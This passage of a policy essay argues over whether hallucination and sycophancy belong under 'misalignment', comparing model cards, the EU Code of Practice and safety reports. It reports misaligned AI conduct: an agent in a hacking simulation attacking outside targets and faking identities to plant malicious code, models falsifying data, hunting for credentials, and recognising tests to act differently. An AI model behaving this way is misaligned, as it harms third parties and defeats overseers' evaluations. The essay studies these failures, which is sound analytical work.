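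The items can overlap, but the separation still matters. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies must always assess four specified risks, including loss of control. The Code names misalignment, but not hallucination, as a possible source of loss of control. It also names deception, which its glossary defines as behaviour that "systematically" produces false beliefs in others. Read literally, this includes a model that always gives Barack Obama's birthplace, wrongly, as Chicago, even if it has no information to the contrary. The drafters probably didn't intend this, since their examples concern models that evade oversight.

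The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers hallucination in its section on reliability, along with basic reasoning errors and failures on unfamiliar inputs, and covers misalignment in its section on loss of control. Its definitions barely support this division. A reliable system "functions as intended by the developer or user", and a misaligned one tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society. An invented court precedent fails both standards. The report also calls an early chatbot that threatened a user misaligned because it "produced outputs no one intended", which is true of nearly every hallucination. The division makes sense only under a narrower definition the report uses elsewhere, in which misaligned systems have goals that conflict with people's intentions.

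The guide from CSIS, a policy research organisation in Washington, is similarly unclear about whether a hallucination is a mild case of misalignment or something that people mistake for it. Its definition of misalignment covers any divergence from what developers or users intended, yet it calls hallucinations "ordinary errors" and "failures of reliability". It places them at one end of a spectrum, with strategic rule-breaking in the middle and lasting malign objectives at the far end. The guide warns against confusing misalignment with other behaviour, but it also refers to "forms of misalignment" that differ in urgency.

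| Document | Where hallucination belongs | What alignment or misalignment covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, card for Claude Sonnet 5 | In the alignment assessment | Sycophancy, resistance to misuse, risky actions on the model's own initiative |
| OpenAI, card for GPT-6 Astra | In its own chapter | Getting round restrictions, misleading users, overstating success |
| *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* | A separate item in the list of propensities | Conflict with human intent or human values |
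| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Under reliability | Behaviour or goals that conflict with people's intentions |
| Chen and colleagues, on automated researchers | One of ten "alignment failures" | Sycophancy, deception, social bias and others |
| CSIS | Among "ordinary errors" | Any divergence from what developers or users intended |

Using one word for all undesired behaviour leads to confusion about evidence, remedies, company claims and responsibility.

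### Treating evidence about one failure as evidence about another

Dung's 2023 article draws conclusions about future risks from current cases, including ChatGPT's confident falsehoods. That inference is justified only if there is reason to think that whatever makes a model invent a date would make a stronger one resist human control, and calling both behaviors misalignment does not provide one. LawZero's essay reasons in the opposite direction, using tests of scheming agents to support an account that also covers sycophancy.

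According to AAP's press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), hallucinations have become less common, but some models can now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. Someone who saw the drop in hallucinations as progress on misalignment in general might miss that this change in behaviour makes safety tests harder to trust.

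A new model can also do better than its predecessor on some measures in a company's assessment and worse on others. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Mild misbehaviour fell from 19.46% of tasks with Sol to 13.62% with Astra. Astra was also flagged less often for deception and concealed uncertainty, but it searched for passwords and other credentials more often.

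One failure sometimes predicts another, but researchers have to show this case by case, since the failures in *Alignment Forecasting* by Chen and colleagues often appeared separately. Even two tests of the same failure may give different results. When the automated researchers improved a model's score on only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

### Choosing a remedy that does not fit the cause

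The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an invented discount fare for bereaved passengers as one example of hallucination. It suggests reducing such errors by retrieving relevant documents for the model or by training it to be more factual. For misalignment, it suggests examining the model's internal workings, monitoring its reasoning and using other AI systems to oversee it. A developer who treated the invented fare as a sign of bad motives could apply all three misalignment measures without giving the model the fare rules.

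Simhi and colleagues' results show a similar mismatch, since telling models to be factual hardly helped with questions they could not answer. Giving a flattering model more information is the opposite mistake. In the conversations Tang, Wei and colleagues studied, the models' reasoning often contained the correct position when they gave in, so repeating the facts would probably have done little.

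Behaviour that looks hostile can also have an ordinary cause, such as a gap in the instructions. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra sometimes attacked outside targets, for example by inventing identities to get malicious code into an open-source project. It attacked in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, but in only 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. Much of the behaviour therefore depended on how Astra interpreted the missing instruction. Clearer instructions are a good remedy for that gap, but developers cannot anticipate every gap, and a trustworthy agent should avoid deceiving strangers without being told to.

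### Interpreting "best-aligned"

Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far "by a significant margin", but said it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model the company had released. The two statements are compatible because a more capable model may misbehave less often but do more harm when it does (see *Section 4a*).

People also give capable models more work. In OpenAI's replayed tasks, 0.135% of Sol's runs and 0.063% of Astra's received a flag at level 3 or above. If a company gave Sol one million similar tasks and Astra three million, it should expect about 1,350 such flags from Sol and 1,890 from Astra, even though each of Astra's tasks is less than half as likely to be flagged.

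If hallucination counts as misalignment, a model can also seem better aligned because it knows more. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that Mythos Preview answered 70.2% of questions correctly on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual recall, against about 46% for the best earlier Claude model. Its score on MASK, which measures honesty under pressure, was 95.4%, the same as the previous best. Both results appear in the alignment chapter, but only the second is directly about honesty. Anthropic's overall judgement drew on much other evidence, so the extra knowledge may have had little effect on it, but readers can't tell how much from the phrase "best-aligned".

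Any overall ranking of models by alignment requires deciding how many invented facts are as bad as one act of sabotage, and there is no obvious way to decide. Anthropic makes such overall comparisons when it writes that Sonnet 5 falls short of the "levels of alignment" of its more capable models, and that Mythos 5 is "roughly comparable" to Opus 4.8 in tests of behaviour. A risk rating can also change for reasons other than the model's behaviour in tests. For Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", mainly because incidents involving other evaluations had made the company less certain.

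OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents the model as the most intelligent and best aligned in the world. Astra falsified data far less often than Sol in a simulated research task run by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Sol did so in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. But in up to 50.6% of Apollo's samples, depending on how long Astra reasoned, it mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, according to the AI news site Transformer.

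OpenAI tried to allow for this in its own comparison by excluding tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This supports the claim of improvement, but a model can recognise a test without writing that down, and OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning revealed less about its misbehaviour than Sol's did. It would be more accurate to say that Astra had fewer flagged actions than Sol in these tests than to call it "best aligned".

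### Losing sight of the developer's choice

Calling a model misaligned describes a fault in the model, which leaves out much of what happened with the flattering GPT-4o update. OpenAI chose the reward and released the update despite some testers' doubts. Measuring how often the model flattered people would not reveal either decision.

CSIS suggests that post-training rewards can teach models to answer confidently when they do not know, but later describes hallucinations as accidental. A false answer may be accidental in that nobody, including the model, aimed for it, but it is also predictable because people chose a scoring rule that gives no credit for "I don't know".

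Narrower terms can hide a company's choice just as well. Calling an invented fact a "reliability problem" makes it sound like a worn part, even if the company knew that its rewards encouraged guessing. The EU's Code does better for serious incidents, because companies must report the root causes and the factors that contributed to the model's outputs, which could include a badly chosen reward. But the report goes to the authorities, not the public, and most flattery and invented facts never lead to a serious incident.

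### Why some people prefer the broad label

People who use the broad label can point out that users suffer the same harm whatever caused it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. A patient who follows such an answer can be hurt whether or not the model had a goal. The EU's reporting rules similarly give a company ten days to report a death that involved its model and fifteen to report serious harm to someone's physical or mental health, whatever the model's aims. The company would therefore have to report flattery that seriously worsened a user's mental illness, just as it would have to report such harm by a scheming agent.

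The harm that hallucination and sycophancy cause is a good reason to take them seriously, but it doesn't require a common name for them. Rules can refer to harm directly, as the EU's do. The argument for a common name is stronger when it also considers who has the evidence. Outsiders can see what a model does, but the best evidence of why, such as training records and internal activity, usually belongs to the developer. If misalignment requires a bad motive, users and regulators can seldom establish it without the company's help. A behavioural definition lets them complain based on the evidence they have.

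The failures may also have a common source in training. Domingues and colleagues found that fine-tuning models on flattery or invented facts could make them more deceptive and hostile. If developers give each failure to a different team, they may miss a cause that affects several at once. Chen, Wen and Kirchner offer some practical evidence that it helps to work on the failures together. Their automated researchers reduced all ten failures in two larger models during week-long runs. In another trial, an AI agent trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples and brought its scores on the ten failures close to the released model's.

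But a single training programme can contain separate fixes for separate problems, so success on all ten does not show that they share a cause. The evidence for a common cause is also much stronger for models that researchers deliberately trained to behave badly than for ordinary chatbots. This evidence justifies looking for links between failures, but not assuming they exist.

The most persuasive argument for the broad label is about how companies behave. Developers who regard flattery as a matter of tone will weigh fixing it against user ratings and release dates, and the GPT-4o update shows how bad the results can be. OpenAI now requires its most capable models to pass certain alignment tests before staff can use them, so calling a failure an alignment problem may help make it grounds for stopping a release. A developer free to call the same failure a quality problem can avoid that obstacle.

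However, a company can classify a failure separately from misalignment and still address it. OpenAI treats hallucination separately from alignment and still reports that Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than Sol. If a company calls every failure misalignment, people may also get used to the word and pay less attention when it refers to something dangerous. In OpenAI's replayed tasks, for example, Astra received more than two hundred mild flags for every serious one. Marks objects to stretching the term partly because it loses meaning this way.

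### What a more exact vocabulary would fix

CSIS recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, help develop common templates for classifying and reporting misaligned behaviour. A useful template would record what the model did, the resulting harm, the cause if known, and any evidence about the model's knowledge or aims. Google DeepMind's distinction between misalignment and mistakes could then be one entry on the form rather than the criterion for which failures to report.

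Such a template would mainly help prevent people from treating evidence about one failure as evidence about another. A drop in invented facts would be reported only as a drop in invented facts, and anyone who wanted to infer something about scheming from it would have to argue for the connection. Experiments would still be needed to show whether the connection exists.

More exact terms for these failures would make claims such as "best-aligned" easier to check, because readers could see whether a model had become more honest, more knowledgeable or less inclined to break rules. But readers could not tell from the terms alone whether a model behaved well only because it recognised the test, or how much damage it could do in the jobs people will give it.

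Better names would help less with choosing remedies. "Hallucination" is more specific than "misalignment", but it still covers errors with different causes. Training a model to decline to answer, for instance, worked much better on the unconnected guesses that Cheang and colleagues describe than on errors based on a misleading association. Developers have to investigate the cause to choose the right remedy, and a precise name for the output can give the false impression that they already have.

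The developer's responsibility would still be hard to determine, because even a perfect description of a model's behaviour leaves out what the company rewarded and which warnings it ignored. A template could include fields for this information, but only the developer could supply most of it.
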